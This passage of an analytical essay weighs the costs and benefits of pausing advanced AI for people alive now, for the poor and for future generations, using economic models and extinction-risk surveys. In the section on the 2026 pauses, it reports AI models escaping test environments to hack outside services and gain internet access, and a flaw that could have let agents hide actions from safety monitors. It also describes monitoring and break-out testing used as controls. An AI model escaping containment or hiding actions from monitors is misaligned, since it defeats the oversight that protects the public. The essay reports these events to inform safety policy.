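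They also reject MacAskill's comparison between longtermists and the campaigners who fought slavery. Those campaigners helped later generations, but they were responding to an injustice of their own time. Someone who works only to prevent extinction in the far future may do nothing about today's injustices.

This argument, like the contractualist case for malaria nets, is weaker against a warning about the next ten years than against concern for the year 3000. An early catastrophe would also kill poor people, who would have had the least say in causing it. Jecker and colleagues support their claim that the danger is not imminent with a book from 2008, which is a poor guide to AI in 2026. They also do not measure how much attention warnings of extinction take from other problems. Articles about extinction might replace articles about biased hiring software, but they might also replace articles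 on unrelated topics such as sport.

Others reply that bioethics should become multigenerational and consider people now alive, their children and people not yet conceived together. Many measures would serve all three groups. Independent tests before release could reveal whether a medical AI system fails on African patients and whether it deceives its supervisors. A requirement to keep training human doctors would protect patients next year and in 2060.

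But some choices do set these groups against each other, and calling the approach multigenerational doesn't resolve those conflicts. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many will look for discrimination and how many for catastrophic risks. Under the most extreme form of longtermism, all ten could work on catastrophic risks, since so many more people may live in the future. The minimum described above rules this out if present people would fall below it for a small gain in safety. People can still disagree when the gain is large, and Jecker and colleagues' demand for fairness doesn't settle how to divide the inspectors either.

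### What the figures leave out

Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work on which groups and places are most exposed to AI and which could adapt most easily if they lost jobs. These groups may only partly overlap. A well-paid programmer with savings in a large city may be highly exposed but soon find other work, while a 58-year-old office clerk in a small town may not find another job so quickly.

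To separate the effect of AI on junior hiring from that of remote work, economists need to know which firms use AI, what they use it for, and where their staff work. If remote work is the main cause of the decline in junior hiring, firms that bring people back to the office should start hiring juniors again even if they use a lot of AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is not enough, because the adopters may have been planning to hire fewer people anyway.

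It is harder to find out how long the losses last. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) presents a dashboard that tracks employment each month by age and exposure to AI. But people leave the group aged 22 to 25 as they age and others replace them, so a steady gap in employment could mean that each cohort loses out for a few years or for life. Researchers would have to follow the same people for a decade or more, including those who never got a first job and so never appeared in an employer's records.

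Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier waves of technology eventually led to continued employment and rising real wages. But the case of the weavers shows that an average over generations is not enough to judge whether a transition is fair. For this one, economists would also need to compare the lifetime earnings of displaced workers and graduates shut out of jobs with the gains of AI's owners, and find out how much of those gains reaches those who lost out while they are still alive.

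## What a delay costs the living and what it buys

Missing junior jobs can be counted from payroll records, but there are no such records of how many people a delay in advanced AI would kill or save. Before recommending a pause of any particular length, people who hold any of the five positions have to estimate how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how soon, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much waiting would lower that risk.

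### How many deaths AI could prevent

AI could not immediately save all the 62 million people who die each year, because its treatments would still need to be tested, manufactured and delivered. Covid vaccines show how uneven delivery can be. Mass vaccination began in December 2020, only eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but a year later fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

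Suppose AI could eventually prevent 80% of deaths, and the share it prevents rises steadily from zero to that level over the ten years after launch. It would prevent about 2.5 million deaths in the first year, 22 million in the fifth and 50 million a year from the eleventh. Launching a year later would delay every stage of that rise. About 2.5 million more people would die during the year of delay and about 5 million more in each of the next nine years, for a total of nearly 50 million.

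A slow rollout therefore changes who dies because of a delay, but hardly changes how many. A man of 78 with a failing heart would probably die before the treatment reached him, whatever the launch date. People who would fall ill later in the decade lose the most from a delay.

A delay does less harm if medical work can continue in the meantime. During a pause in training larger systems, drug companies and hospitals could keep using the systems they already have, so people would lose only the treatments that needed better ones. The harm therefore depends largely on how useful existing AI is in medicine. The economist Charles Jones mentions protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images, but progress in these areas does not by itself mean fewer deaths. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published a trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease that AI had helped to discover. Patients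 on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, but the trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so it could not show whether anyone lived longer. Results like this make it more plausible that AI will speed up medicine, but they are far from showing that it could soon prevent most deaths.

### How likely a catastrophe is

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their mean estimate of existential risk was above 10%. The median was 5% for a question about the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% for a question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI.

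Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than the disaster itself. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that many of them had no firm estimate. They also answered in 2023, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects over decades.

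The questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, which theories of justice treat differently, and none covered how much a pause would lower the risk. The survey is good evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but a government could not use it to determine whether the risk of launching a particular system next year is 2% or 20%.

For people now alive, the longest pause worth considering depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose a successful launch would save everyone who would otherwise die during a pause. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to an expected 82 million deaths, about as many as occur in 16 months at the present rate. Even a pause that removed the whole risk would therefore improve the average living person's chance of survival only if it lasted less than 16 months. The limit would be about 13 years if the risk were 10%, and about 33 years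 if it were 25%. Jones uses 1% as a cautious benchmark, while Amodei's range is 10 to 25%, so informed people could disagree by decades about the longest pause worth considering.

### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI classes as critical. Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August.

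OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began isolating risky work more strictly from the internet and, for the first time, monitoring all reinforcement learning that gives its stronger models access to tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI acknowledges that the stronger security imposed great costs on its research and delayed it.

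These changes did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, which OpenAI then fixed.

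The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a review earlier in the year by the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

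A company can also delay a model after training it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It says its new requirements slow releases.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. No incident had prompted the pause. Pretraining is the stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, with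 more than 100 other employees to follow, and dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Developers can clearly find and fix dangerous flaws in a few weeks, but how far these pauses lowered the risk of catastrophe is much less certain because nobody measured that risk before and after. Most of the repairs were to security and monitoring, which may do little about a system with harmful goals that people trust and release. The September escape could mean that the first pause was too short, or that each new model exposes flaws that nobody would have found by waiting.

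Still, a short pause can be worthwhile even if it reduces risk only slightly. About 2.4 million people die in two weeks. Even if a launch would have saved them all, a two-week pause would improve the average living person's chance of survival if it cut a 10% risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. A two-year pause would have to cut it by about 1.4 points. Serious security repairs could plausibly achieve the smaller reduction. The 2026 pauses don't reliably indicate whether two years of work would achieve the larger one, because developers may fix the easiest problems first.

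Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an earlier launch, because fast progress soon reduces the danger, while waiting achieves little if progress is very slow. The longest waits make sense when progress is fairly slow but continues.

A pause of a year or two would also need rivals to cooperate. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday in September. Amodei had called for an extra year or two. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. In his November essay, Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed that companies assess the risks before each training run and that a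 regulator be able to ban the release of any model that proved too dangerous.

### Wealth, longer lives and the price of safety

Economic growth is another thing the living may lose by waiting. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal the following year, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate *g* for each year people use it, but each year also carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

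*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American this is about 6, because official valuations put a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000.

If AI brings growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10. People should then continue developing AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and the survey results are far too vague for anyone to choose between them.

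In the first case, how long people should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. On that assumption, even infinite wealth would raise the average American's well-being by only a sixth, so there is little to gain from taking the risk.

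Jones also considers a single risk at launch and asks what happens if AI halves the death rate as well as making people richer. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in his model.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

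Longer lives make such a difference because, in the model, extra years of life do not have diminishing value the way extra cars do. Jones assumes a death rate of 1% a year and discounts the future by another 1%, after allowing for births. A life is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. If AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, a life is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Someone who cared only about length of life would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, which accounts for most of the 29% and 26.5% in the table.

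In these welfare models, an imaginary planner adds up everyone's well-being, does not need anyone's consent, and treats killing people as no worse than failing to save them. Jones points out that his model also treats a tenth of the population dying the same as a 10% chance of extinction, though many people would feel that extinction is worse. His results are especially hard to accept when he gives the future almost full weight. If AI then halves the death rate and makes people infinitely rich, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90%, because so many future people would live longer. A non-consequentialist has good reason to deny that their gains could justify probably killing everyone alive.

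A non-consequentialist can still use the part of the model that compares gains and losses within one person's life. If the benefit of extra wealth falls quickly as people get richer, hardly anyone who is already comfortable would accept a several per cent chance of dying to get more of it. So a developer who wants to impose a risk that large cannot justify it by economic growth and has to show that AI would save lives.

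Poorer people may reasonably accept more risk for the same growth. On the middle assumption in the table, an American with average consumption would accept an annual risk of up to about 1.7% for growth of 10%, while someone with half as much would accept 4%. Any launch would expose both to the same risk, so adding up their interests does not settle whose level of caution should prevail.

Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until people cannot make it any safer, but his calculations leave out this option. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed the best answer in some cases, and that in those cases some pause was better than none.

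Spending money may provide some of the same safety as a delay. In his later paper, Jones compares the danger from AI with the danger from Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to Covid, which killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head.

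Jones supposes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's national output would eliminate half of that removable part. He finds it is then best to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he varied these figures across 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

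These results count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They add that the longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it.

Spending on safety is much better for the old and the sick than waiting, because they give up some money rather than their chance of treatment. The computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring is one such expense. But Jones has no measurements of how much spending improves safety, and some repairs take weeks however much a company spends. A government that spent generously on safety might shorten the pause it needs, but nobody knows by how much.

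### What each position says about a pause

The table assumes that every leading developer stops its largest training runs, that an immediate launch would carry about a 10% risk of extinction, and that existing AI stays in use. About half the people now alive would die during a fifty-year pause.

| Position | Two weeks | Two years | Fifty years | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
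| Risking everyone's future needs consent | Yes, because nobody has agreed to the launch | Yes, if governments use the time to ask informed voters | Only if voters keep renewing it | The size of the risk: if it were minute, developers would not need special consent |
| Speed for people alive today | Yes, if there are serious flaws to fix | Only if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.4 points | No, unless ordinary medicine greatly slows ageing first | The deaths AI could prevent: if it would save few living people, they would lose little by waiting |
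| Individual complaints | Yes, because waiting hardly changes anyone's prospects | Yes, if it makes everyone much safer, though the dying have a strong claim against it | No, if treatments would have reached most of today's adults | How much delay lowers the risk: if hardly at all, those who die waiting have the stronger complaint |
| Protecting the worst-off generation | Yes | Yes, while the living have enough | Yes under strict maximin if waiting is safe; no under a threshold once the living lack enough | The size of the risk: strict maximin would allow a launch if early extinction were no longer realistic |
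| Leaving later generations their options | Yes, if developers learn from it | Yes, for as long as they keep learning | No, because enforcing it could create a power nobody can remove | How much delay lowers the risk: if people learn nothing by waiting, they should stop waiting |
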